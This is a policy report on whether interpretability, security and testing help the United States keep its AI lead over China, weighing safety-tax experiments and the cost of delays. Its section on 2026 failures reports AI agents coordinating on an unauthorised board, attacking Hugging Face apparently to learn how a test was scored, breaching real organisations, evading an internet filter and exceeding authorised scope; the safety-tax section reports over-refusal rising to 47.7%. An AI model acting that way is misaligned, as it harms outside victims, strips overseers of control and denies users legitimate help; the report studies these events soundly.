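# Do Interpretability, Security and Testing Help a Nation Lead in AI?

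## The claim, and what it means for a nation to lead in AI

A government that wants its country to lead in artificial intelligence (AI) can pay for computing power, electricity, chips and talent. It can also pay for research into how AI models work, protection of those models against theft and misuse, and tests of what they can do. Analysts and officials, especially in the United States, disagree about this second kind of spending. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that a country needs such work to stay ahead. David Sacks, a technology investor who was President Trump's "AI czar", takes the opposing view that the American lead over China is a matter of months and that anything that slows American companies uses up that lead.

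In this report, "safety work" means interpretability research, AI security and testing. How much it matters to leadership in AI depends on what a country wants to lead in. A country may want the best model, the most users abroad, the widest use at home or the strongest armed forces, and a laboratory study that does nothing for one of these aims may matter a good deal for another.

### What the work consists of

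Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT turns text into numbers and combines them with billions of other numbers, called weights, that it learned in training. Its engineers can describe this procedure and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a method from Anthropic, a leading American developer, that translates a model's internal numerical states into ordinary text. An inspector could check that text for signs that the model is about to behave deceptively, though the translation takes a lot of computing power. *AI Forge* (2026), a programme guide from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, defines interpretability more broadly. Its definition includes studying a model's failures without access to its internals, which would count as testing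 under the narrower definition.

AI security means protecting models, their weights and the systems around them against theft, sabotage and misuse, and containing a model's own unauthorised actions. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, so a thief who copies them gets the product of an expensive training run without paying for it. For example, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 (archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) calls for new technical standards for data centres that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors".

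Testing, or evaluation, measures what a model can do, how reliably it does so and how it fails, both before and after release. In its Action Plan, the White House asked CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, to examine Chinese frontier models (those among the most capable at the time) for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points.

Much of this work needs companies and governments to coordinate, because companies hold the models and most of the computing power, while governments hold intelligence about threats. For example, American agencies and companies give outside researchers computing power, data and training through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Frazier and Rozenshtein report that its two-year pilot supported more than 600 research and education projects. In one, a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette studied the security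 problems that AI coding assistants create.

### The argument of Frazier and Rozenshtein

Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, who teach or direct programmes at law schools in Texas and Minnesota, published their essay on the legal website Lawfare in May 2026. They reject the assumption that more testing means slower development, which both sides shared in a debate they consider finished. The "doomers" wanted the government or a third party to test models before release. The "accelerationists", including the Trump administration, wanted little intervention until existing law had visibly failed. Frazier and Rozenshtein read the administration's signals in the spring of 2026, which they admit were inconsistent, as evidence that the White House had begun to reject the assumption too.

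They define AI dominance as developing and deploying the most capable models at a pace and scale beyond what adversaries manage. Deployment is therefore half of leading, and they argue that it depends on confidence. Armed forces and companies will hold back from the most powerful models until they believe the technology is reliable, effective and controllable, an argument that the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body to Congress, had made before them. And without safeguards that work, a developer cannot put on general sale a model that would help people attack computer networks or make pathogens. Confidence requires knowledge of what models can do, where they fail and how risky they are. Companies will not produce enough of that knowledge by themselves, because each laboratory follows its own research agenda and directs its computing power to whatever earns most. The government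 should therefore pay for more of this research and help the companies coordinate.

Frazier and Rozenshtein offer figures only for the premise about companies. They quote the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which calculated that private firms invest roughly $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to NAIRR. They add that the National Security Commission called for $32 billion of non-defence AI research by fiscal year 2026, and that actual spending was about a tenth of that. Both figures describe AI research in general, and neither isolates interpretability, security or testing. A NAIRR grant, for example, can pay for a study of model security or for a university course. The figures show that the public research budget is small compared with the private one, which nobody disputes, but they don't show the size of any shortfall in safety work.

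The argument depends more on the premise about deployment, which has less support. Frazier and Rozenshtein point to uneven adoption and to a public backlash that has stalled infrastructure projects. But uneven adoption has several possible causes, and a town may oppose a data centre because it is worried about electricity bills. In the Action Plan, the White House blamed slow adoption on distrust and poor understanding of the technology, but also on complex regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. Better science would help with only some of these causes.

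To address this, they want Congress to write NAIRR into law and enlarge it, bring more AI experts into federal service, and give more money to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent body of CAISI. They cite the semiconductor industry as a precedent. When American chipmakers fell behind Japan, Congress put nearly $1 billion into a joint research project with industry. That project was about making chips, so it is a better precedent for public research funding in general than for safety work.

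They want the executive branch to do three things sooner. It should rebuild the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, which had lost about a third of its staff. It should use the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets the president organise industry for national defence, to survey the leading laboratories every quarter on their most capable models, including those used only internally. And it should use the same act to broker voluntary agreements among the laboratories on sharing information about risks and when to withhold a model with dangerous capabilities. The act gives participating companies a defence against antitrust suits, which they could face if they settled these matters among themselves.

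### The case that every month counts

Sacks argues that the US lead is too small to allow for delay. In June 2026, he said that an "FDA for AI" could lose the US the race, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. He was referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a medicine before anyone may sell it. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said. "So really, every month counts." In January, he had told an audience at Davos that he feared a "fit of pessimism" in the West, according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026). His example of overregulation then was Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centres.

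President Trump's administration shares the premise. In the introduction to *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House writes that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance". The plan's first policy heading is the removal of red tape, and under it the White House lists Trump's repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI as a step already taken. But Trump has accepted some oversight. The week before Sacks spoke, he signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for companies to share certain advanced models.

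The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because Sacks does not estimate how long a given measure would take. If the lead is six months and a rule delays every American release by three, the public lead is halved, provided that China does not wait as well. A constant delay shortens the lead by three months only once, but the loss grows if each model helps to build the next, because a late model then delays its successor further.

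He also criticizes something different from what Frazier and Rozenshtein defend. An approval system for models is regulation because it binds companies and can stop a release. A research grant, a larger budget for a testing centre or a security standard for the government's own data centres does not bind private developers or delay their products. These measures do take money, as well as researchers and chips that might have gone to making models more capable. A person can therefore accept everything Sacks said on Fox Business and still vote to fund interpretability research.

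The two positions conflict on one point, Frazier and Rozenshtein's agreements to withhold dangerous models. Even if voluntary, these agreements would cause the kind of delay that Sacks counts. The pair's quarterly survey is also closer to regulation than to funding because it relies on a legal power to question companies, although answering it would not delay any release. A legislator can support the spending without the agreements, and should ask for a separate justification of each.

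### Three strengths of the claim

People who connect safety work with leadership may mean that the work is compatible with leading, that it helps, or that a nation cannot lead without it. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

The easiest claim to establish is that a nation can do this work and still lead in AI. One example is enough, at least for the amount of work that country does. The United States is an example, because its companies build the strongest models, and both they and the government do some interpretability research and testing. To find out how much more it could do without losing its lead, one would have to measure the work's drawbacks, such as capability given up, computing power diverted and weeks added before release.

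Safety work helps the United States lead in AI if it puts the country further ahead than it would have been without that work. Researchers can't observe that alternative, but they can make smaller comparisons. They can check whether agencies that had test results adopted a model sooner than similar agencies that had none, whether a security measure stopped a theft that succeeded elsewhere, or whether an interpretability tool found a fault that cheaper methods had missed. A simple correlation between leading and spending on safety would be misleading, because a country with rich AI companies can afford more of everything.

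The strongest version is the necessity claim, that a nation cannot gain or keep AI leadership without investing in interpretability, security and testing. A single country that leads while spending little on them counts against this claim, and Frazier and Rozenshtein come close to describing one. They report that federal spending on AI research has been a tenth of the recommended level. They suspect that American laboratories devote little computing power to studying how models behave, yet they observe that these laboratories lead the world. If they are right about all this, the United States gained its lead without much safety work.

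A defender can answer that private effort is national effort too, and that nobody outside the companies knows how large it is. That is a fair point and weakens the counterexample, but the defender cannot use an unknown amount of work to show that the work was necessary. The better answer is that the claim is about the future. The defender may say that companies could sell earlier chatbots with a shallow understanding of them because the chatbots' mistakes were mostly embarrassing, whereas a model that can break into a power company's network is a different kind of product. This is plausible, but it makes the claim a forecast, which must specify how little spending, on models of what ability, would shrink the lead, and by what date.

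Frazier and Rozenshtein make the claim in two of its three strengths within a few lines. They write that the nation that best understands frontier systems "will likely be the nation best positioned to deploy them at scale", which means that understanding helps. Their closing sentence calls understanding a "prerequisite for sustained AI leadership", which means that it is necessary. Their argument about confidence and deployment supports the milder claim, which is enough for a budget decision if the help is worth more than it costs.

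### What the Action Plan promised, and what followed

The White House had adopted a narrow form of the claim that safety work helps ten months before the essay appeared. In AGORA's copy of the Action Plan, the relevant passage begins by acknowledging that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood". According to the plan, engineers often cannot explain an output, so they find it hard to predict how a system will behave, which makes advanced AI difficult to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. The plan states that the United States will be "better able" to use AI in high-stakes national security work if researchers achieve fundamental breakthroughs in interpretability; control, which DARPA defines as techniques for building systems that reliably carry out human intent; and adversarial robustness, a system's ability to keep working properly under deliberate attack.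 Nothing in the passage suggests that the country would lose its lead without these breakthroughs.

The plan recommends a technology programme under DARPA, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF) as partners; priority for interpretability, control and robustness in the next national plan for AI research; and a hackathon in which academics would probe AI systems for weaknesses. On testing and security, it recommends guidelines to help federal agencies run their own evaluations, testbeds for trying out AI in realistic settings, and cooperation with developers against hackers and disloyal insiders. It sets no funding amount for the research in the three fields. It also doesn't direct anyone to act on its recommendations, as Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’* pointed out on the day the plan was released.

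DARPA took up its part about ten months after the plan, when it and the NSF announced AI Forge on 1 June 2026. In this programme, university teams work on problems that government and industry have chosen together. At a workshop in January, eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies had agreed on fifteen research challenges. Some would interest any AI company, such as tracing which internal mechanism caused a decision, while others are specific to government, such as keeping an AI agent from carrying information between classification levels.

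The programme's rationale matches Frazier and Rozenshtein's premise about the market. DARPA says private industry leaves these problems "underfunded and under-explored" because they lack an immediate commercial payoff. DARPA is more careful than Frazier and Rozenshtein about whether solving them would speed adoption. It says that AI Forge "hypothesizes" that shared early-stage research can accelerate the use of AI by industry and federal agencies.

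Nobody can yet test the hypothesis on the programme's results. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities what they could contribute. In late August 2026 the programme's website, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, showed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. The first cycle of challenges has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. The organisers have drawn up nine challenges for the second cycle and added a fourth field, AI assurance, which GovSignals describes as verifying difficult AI results and justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change.

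AI Forge's funding is modest. A Department of War release of October 2026, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, puts it at $40 million but doesn't give the period it covers or how it is divided between the agencies. Single projects last up to a year and cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA posts AI Forge Program RFI*. If the whole amount went to projects within that range, it would pay for 13 to 53 of them. The NSF's capacity is also in doubt. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan objected that the White House had given the foundation sweeping new duties while "gutting" it.

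### Five races

In the Action Plan, the White House says that to lead in AI, the country must have the most powerful systems and also lead in applying them. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) divides leadership into five races. Brian Jackson, who works at RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, takes the five from a 2025 paper by Kahl and Mitre and another by Predd. He does not say how to measure who is ahead in each race. The measures below are ones that governments or researchers already use or could assemble.

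| Race | What would show who is ahead | Where the figures could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Scores of each country's best model on the same tests, converted into months | Benchmark indexes, such as Epoch's |
| Adoption across the economy | Share of firms that use AI; productivity gains on realistic tasks | The Census Bureau's business survey; the sector studies that the Action Plan asks for |
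| The global AI ecosystem | Foreign sales of chips, cloud services and models; users; whose technical standards others follow | Company accounts, download counts, trade data |
| Military and intelligence use | Systems in service, and how well they perform | The comparative assessments that the Action Plan asks the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to update |
| Avoiding a race to the bottom in safety | Number, severity and cost of AI incidents; safeguards that developers keep under competitive pressure | Incident records, such as those of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries |

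A country can be ahead in one race and behind in another, and two countries can each lead the same race by different measures. In the ecosystem race, the United States is far ahead on revenue. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. But most of the Chinese companies let anyone download the weights of their best models for free, and these open-weight models have become popular everywhere, including in the United States. Free downloads add nothing to revenue, but they may determine whose technology foreign firms build on.

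The race to avoid a race to the bottom differs from the other four because it concerns a disaster that could reach every country, whoever is in front. Jackson describes it in two ways. In his list, it means avoiding a slide in safety standards that ends in a large-scale disaster, which no nation can achieve alone. In his summary, it is a race to manage large-scale AI risk, and one nation could be better at that than another. The wording matters because if managing risk is part of what leading means, the claim that a nation needs safety work to lead is true by definition. A fair test of the claim is whether safety work brings success in the other four races.

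Safety work would affect each of these contests differently. In the contest to build the best model, it could slow development or keep rivals from copying the result. Sacks's estimate in months applies only to this contest. Safety work could speed adoption and military use if buyers and commanders wait for evidence of reliability, as Frazier and Rozenshtein believe. It could help a nation build the leading ecosystem if foreign customers prefer a supplier whose models have passed tests.

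Jackson adds that the benefits at stake in any of the races arrive over years, and that accidents and misuse subtract from them. He would measure the net benefit, by which a resilient runner-up could overtake the initial winner. This measure usefully combines speed and damage, but it is much harder to observe than a test score because it requires an estimate of accidents that did not happen.

### The American lead in months

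Analysts most often measure the lead in months. They take the best Chinese model's current score on a set of tests and count how long ago an American model first reached that score. In 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that, across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models scored about as well as American models had six and a half months earlier.

Another method estimates the gap from computing power. The United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, and 80,000 Hours says that researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind on that basis alone. The charity attributes China's shorter actual lag to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to millions of questions. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months. The Institute for Progress,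 an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models and helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would.

These figures are consistent. A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings. A fourfold gain is two doublings, which closes half the gap, and half of 13 months is six and a half. This suggests that the estimates share a model in which each doubling corresponds to a fixed number of months, so they should not count as separate confirmations. 80,000 Hours is also arguing that fear of China is a poor reason for refusing to slow down, and it relays other people's estimates.

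Officials estimate the US lead over China in ranges, without giving a method. In June 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says* (Alper, 2025) reported that Sacks put China three to six months behind. The White House then explained that he had meant models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. A year later he estimated six to nine months, about three months more than before, and drew the same conclusion from it. In an interview before Trump's trip to China, he said that Chinese models could have advanced cyber capabilities within six months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*.

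| Estimate | What it compares | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months (June 2025) | Models | Sacks, no method given |
| 6 to 9 months (June 2026) | Countries' overall position in AI | Sacks, no method given |
| About 6.5 months (2026) | Models | Test scores matched by date |
| About 13 months (2026) | Models that each side's computing power alone would predict | Ratio of computing power |
| 1 to 2 years (June 2025) | Chips | White House clarification |

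Much of the spread comes from comparing different things, but the estimates for models also have subtler sources of error. Date-matching measures how long ago American companies stood where Chinese companies stand now. The lead that matters for policy is the time China needs to match what the United States has today, and the two are equal only if Chinese companies keep advancing at the pace the Americans kept. If American companies stopped the copying, the time China needs could lengthen towards the 13 months that computing power alone implies. Published scores also leave out models that laboratories use only in-house, so the government may not know where the frontier lies. Frazier and Rozenshtein propose their quarterly survey for this reason. If American companies hold back stronger models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lead is larger than the public one.

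The gap between open-weight and closed models is different from the American lead over China. The two are easy to confuse because most leading Chinese companies publish their weights, while most of the strongest American models are closed. If an American company released the weights of its best model, the gap between open and closed models would nearly vanish. The lead over China would not change at first, but it would then probably shrink because Chinese developers could download the model too.

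Many people in Washington have a broader comparison in mind than any of these. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, notes that Chinese models have consistently scored well behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, yet talk of China "catching up" has continued. She attributes this talk to advantages that matter less than they seem to. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity does not help a developer who lacks advanced chips and memory. Talented researchers return to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Her argument concerns frontier capability during a possible slowdown, and it leaves more room for China in the races for adoption and the global ecosystem.

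Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants companies to develop AI more slowly and wrote that such pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have". Sacks wants to preserve the months of lead, while Amodei would use some of them for safety, but both treat the lead as a limited amount of time that a careless policy could use up. On a visit to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a larger lead how large it would have to be before the country could slow down, and none of them had a clear answer.

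## Compare the time safety work takes with the time failures cost

AI researchers use the term safety tax, or alignment tax, for whatever a developer gives up to make a model safer. Safety training can make a model worse at mathematics or programming. Safety measures can use computing power that could have trained a better model or served more customers. They can also delay a model, which is the form of the tax that worries Sacks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), a mathematical treatment of the race to build AI, uses the term for testing that slows a developer down.

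Failures also cause delays. A company whose models break into someone else's network may have to stop training while it repairs its systems, and a serious accident could turn the public against the technology. To judge whether safety work shortens a country's lead, we have to compare the time it takes with the time it saves by preventing failures.

### Reasoning lost in safety training

Researchers measure lost capability by testing a model before and after safety training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR2*, give the idea an exact form. If J₀ is a model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks before safety training and J₁ its score afterwards, the tax is

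T = max(0, J₀ − J₁)

A model that scores the same or better after safety training has lost no performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), however, includes a loss in its definition, stating that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". Experiments can test whether this loss is inevitable, and the results have improved since 2025.

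In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took an open model with 32 billion weights that other researchers had trained to reason (work through a problem in writing before answering). They trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, then tested it on two sets of mathematics problems and one of doctoral-level science questions. When the refusals were short and always followed the same pattern, the model's average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the underlying model had scored before it was trained to reason. The share of dangerous questions to which it gave harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%. When the refusals contained long reasoning, accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the dangerous questions.

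The loss varied between models. After training on the long refusals, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek lost one point on the science questions, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Another reasoning model, LIMO, lost eight points and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suspected that the DeepSeek model lost less because a related model had written the training examples in a style close to its own.

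Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a method on this suspicion in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Before safety training, they ask the model to rewrite each training example in its own words, and they discard rewrites that ramble or comment on the instructions. In a model with 7 billion weights, ordinary training on short refusals cut average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. With rewritten examples, accuracy fell to 48.7%, and the share of safe answers was 96.3% instead of 99.5%. Rewriting recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy, but only a fifth on a second set of safety examples. Part of the measured loss may also come from the researchers cutting answers off after 5,000 tokens, or word fragments. Under that limit, even the reasoning model without safety training scored half as well on a broad knowledge test as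 an ordinary model of the same size.

Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) claims the opposite, that safety and capability can rise together. The laboratory trained an open model from Alibaba that handles text and images. The model's average score on five general tests rose from 61.2% to 68.9%, and it also did much better on safety tests. But the training taught the model to reason at length and rewarded it for accurate knowledge, and either could have raised the general scores. Its score on a test of following instructions fell from 86.3% to 74.9%, which the laboratory describes as "no significant drop".

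A second experiment by Shanghai AI Lab is more convincing because it began with a model that could already reason. After training, the model scored 1.0 point lower on a science test and 1.4 points lower on a mathematics test, but seven to nine points higher on contest mathematics, programming and a mixed test. The share of harmful answers on one safety test fell from 62% to 0.2%. This is good evidence that a developer can make a model safer without weakening its reasoning overall. To tell whether the safety training caused the gains, one would need to compare this model with one that had the same general training but no safety training.

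The newest result, from November 2026, comes from Sun and colleagues. They train a model on safety and reasoning tasks at once. Training changes a model's weights in small steps, and at each step the researchers calculate one direction that would improve safety, s, and another that would improve reasoning, r. If the two conflict, which is the case when their product s·r is negative, they remove the conflicting part of the safety step:

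s′ = s − (s·r / |r|²) r

The corrected step s′ no longer works against reasoning. The researchers prove that the remaining loss grows with the square of the step size, so small steps keep it small. The proof covers only the kind of reasoning tasks used in training. In their experiments, the correction itself added 2.5 points on a mathematics test and 1.2 on a programming test.

Average general scores barely changed, going from 65.5 to 64.8 for a model with 7 billion weights and from 73.4 to 73.8 for one with 14 billion, while the average safety scores of both rose above 90. However, the smaller model lost six points on a programming test. Sun and colleagues also applied the method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights and is far closer in size to a commercial product. The only general score they report for it, on a knowledge test, fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

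Safety training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The original 7-billion-weight model refused 4.7% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. After safety training it refused 47.7% of them, and after further training to correct this it still refused 22.3%. The safety scores published alongside the reasoning results match those of the uncorrected version, so the evidence that reasoning survived appears to come from a model that refused nearly half of these requests. The rate in everyday use would be much lower because most people rarely ask such questions, but staff at hospitals and network-security firms ask them routinely.

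The experiments show that careless safety training can ruin a reasoning model, and that careful training can preserve most or all of its scores on standard tests but causes some unnecessary refusals. The evidence is weaker for the strongest American models, because their developers rarely publish an otherwise identical version without safety training. The experiments also give no reason to think that safety training weakens only one country's models. The three remedies all come from groups in China that have published their methods, so American developers can use them too.

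### Computing power spent on safety

Safety training needs little computing power. Huang and colleagues spent ten minutes on eight high-end chips to teach the short refusals and fifteen minutes to teach the long ones. Safeguards that work while customers use a model can need more computing power over time. For example, a company may run a classifier, a separate model that screens questions and answers for dangerous content. The classifier leaves the main model's abilities intact, but it uses some computing power on every exchange and can block harmless requests. Interpretability research and testing also need chips.

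80,000 Hours relays estimates that each doubling of computing power adds about three and a quarter months of lead. A country that moved 10% of its AI computing power from building better models to safety work would give up 0.15 of a doubling, or about 15 days of its lead. At 20%, it would give up about 32 days. This assumes that its rivals move no computing power to safety work and that safety work never helps to build a better model.

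### Abiri's case that oversight costs little

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must drop oversight to stay ahead. He says this belief depends on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that oversight causes enough delay to matter, and that reaching the frontier first brings more security than hasty deployment destroys. He writes about regulation, but the assumption about delay applies to any safety work that takes time.

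Abiri argues against the idea of a lasting lead by citing how fast China caught up. On a website where users compare the answers of competing models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year. The gaps narrowed even though American companies had about ten times as much computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. Abiri attributes this to falling computing costs, openly published models and researchers who change jobs. He adds that American export controls pushed Chinese companies to do more with fewer chips.

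These figures exaggerate the convergence. Once both countries' models answer almost every question on a test correctly, the gap in scores vanishes even if one country's models are better. On matched dates, the best Chinese models of 2026 were still about six and a half months behind. If a follower takes six months to copy each advance and never catches up, the leader stays ahead even though each advantage is short-lived. Abiri has good evidence that each advantage is short-lived, but less evidence that the lead itself disappears.

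Sacks and Abiri both start from a lead of a few months but disagree about what it means for oversight. Sacks concludes that each month is precious, while Abiri concludes that a few months are worth too little to justify permanent risks. The answer depends on what a country could do with six months of superiority. Abiri concedes that accepting the risks might be rational if a year's advantage brought decisive benefits, such as a breakthrough in defence.

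On delay, he argues that good rules often speed up innovation. He writes that companies report faster development under well-designed governance, that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows towards regulated markets. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental rules, including a review that found they generally had small effects on competitiveness. He also credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD.

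Small effects are evidence that oversight takes little time, but they don't show that it makes anyone faster. The comparison with cars is also weak. Emission standards favoured a different product, the electric car, which created a market for new companies. A duty to test a chatbot creates no such market, except perhaps for companies that sell tests. Companies may also praise their own governance to promote themselves.

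China is a better test, and Abiri describes it himself. Its July 2023 rules on generative AI required companies to register their algorithms and undergo security assessments, and Chinese developers closed much of the gap while those rules were in force. So such oversight is compatible with rapid progress. But the government had removed a general licensing requirement from the draft to support the industry, according to a Reuters report that Abiri cites. Officials apparently expected licensing to slow companies down. Private investors also put almost twelve times as much money into AI in the United States, which had no comparable national rules. They have many other reasons to invest there, but the figure fits poorly with the claim that regulation attracts investment.

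A legislator can infer from Abiri that oversight need not take much time, though the time depends on the measure, and he does not say how many days any measure takes.

### The failures of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for developers. An agent is a model that can carry out a series of actions on a computer by itself. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

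METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

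Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during security evaluations dating back to April. The company had misconfigured the evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In one case, a malicious software package from a model ran on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

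Both companies then stopped part of their work. OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepared its latest models for release for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

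OpenAI paused work again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India. OpenAI ended that run, and by 25 September it had announced a pause in all other training of its most capable models, as well as their evaluation and use with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents that summer in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. According to Reuters' account of that report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

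### Caution, or repairs that came late

Critics of safety work can blame all these weeks of delay on caution, because the companies chose to stop. Its defenders can blame them on the companies having spent too little on security beforehand. Weak security is the cause if better security, available at the time, would have made the pause unnecessary. Caution is the cause if the company would have stopped anyway, for instance because a test predicted a danger that had not yet occurred.

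By this standard, underinvestment explains much of the time lost in the summer. Anthropic could have caught a misconfigured evaluation by checking it before the first run, and the breaches began about three months before the company disclosed them. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents, by which time the victim had gone public. That suggests weak monitoring. Setting up a test network correctly and monitoring its outgoing traffic are ordinary security practices, and engineers can do both while a model trains.

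The September pause is harder to classify. OpenAI had a filter, but it failed, and the company announced a response within days. OpenAI lost the affected run because of that failure, but it stopped all other work as a precaution. Whether the precaution was excessive depends on how many other runs relied on the same kind of filter.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to time lost to caution alone, since the company acted on a test result before the public had the model. But an agent that exceeds its authority is also a faulty product. Customers might have rejected it, or OpenAI might have had to withdraw it after an accident. The country lost useful time only if the fault was harmless or the test was wrong.

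A list of what each company changed during its pause, with the date its engineers first proposed each change, would help settle these cases. If the changes came from a backlog of postponed security work, the company could have made them earlier without stopping. If the engineers had to invent them during the pause, a larger budget for existing security measures would not have prevented the pause.

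The summer's pauses are hard to see in measures of progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation, scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 on its Capabilities Index in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, close to the trend of 14 that Epoch measured from September 2024. But the index is too coarse to show a two-week pause. At the trend rate, scores rise by only about half a point in two weeks, and Epoch's values for one older model differ by almost that much between editions of its tables. GPT-6 Astra also came out on 3 September, so its score cannot reflect OpenAI's second stop or the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. Any slowdown from those would appear in later models' scores.

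### How much of the lead a delay uses up

A lead of six and a half months is about 198 days. A 30-day government review of each new model before release, which would for now be voluntary for companies, would use up 15% of that lead. A two-week pause in training would use up 7%. The table compares these figures with the estimates for computing power and shows how they change with the size of the lead. Sacks's own estimates of the lead have ranged from three to nine months.

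| Measure | Time lost | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 6.5-month lead | Share of a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | 30 days | 33% | 15% | 11% |
| Pause in training | 14 days | 15% | 7% | 5% |
| 10% of computing power moved to safety work | About 15 days | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| 20% of computing power moved to safety work | About 32 days | 35% | 16% | 12% |

The figures for the review and the pause are calculated as if all other work stopped, which rarely happens. A company needs time before a release to prepare its data centres, documentation and prices. If that takes 25 days, a month-long review run in parallel adds only five days, or less than 3% of a lead of six and a half months. During the review, the company can also use the model internally to help develop the next one. A pause in training directly delays the next model, so a two-week pause could set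 the company back more than a month-long review would. Because a national lead depends on the best model from any of the country's companies, a pause at one of them has little effect on that lead if another is just as far ahead.

Safety work saves time overall if the delay it causes, d, is smaller than the time a failure would cost, L, multiplied by the reduction in the probability of that failure, Δp:

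d < Δp × L

By this measure, a review that delays each model by 30 days is a bad way to prevent failures that set the developer back two weeks, even if it prevents one every time. A five-day review would have to make a two-week failure 36 percentage points less likely, which is still a large reduction. But configuring a test network correctly causes no delay, so any reduction in risk is a gain. For a failure that would set the developer back half a year, a five-day delay is worthwhile if it makes the failure about three percentage points less likely. Counting the harm to victims such as Hugging Face, as well as the developer's time, would justify more delay.

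### Could one accident cost a country its lead?

The case for slower and more expensive safety work therefore depends on whether a failure could set a country back far more than the pauses of 2026 did. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Jason Matheny, then the head of RAND, told a committee of the House of Representatives that a major AI accident in the United States "could dissolve our lead", much as nuclear accidents had set back the acceptance of nuclear power. He also saw a commercial advantage in safety. He said government standards and testing had made early American aircraft, cars and medicines safer, which won consumers' trust and then market leadership.

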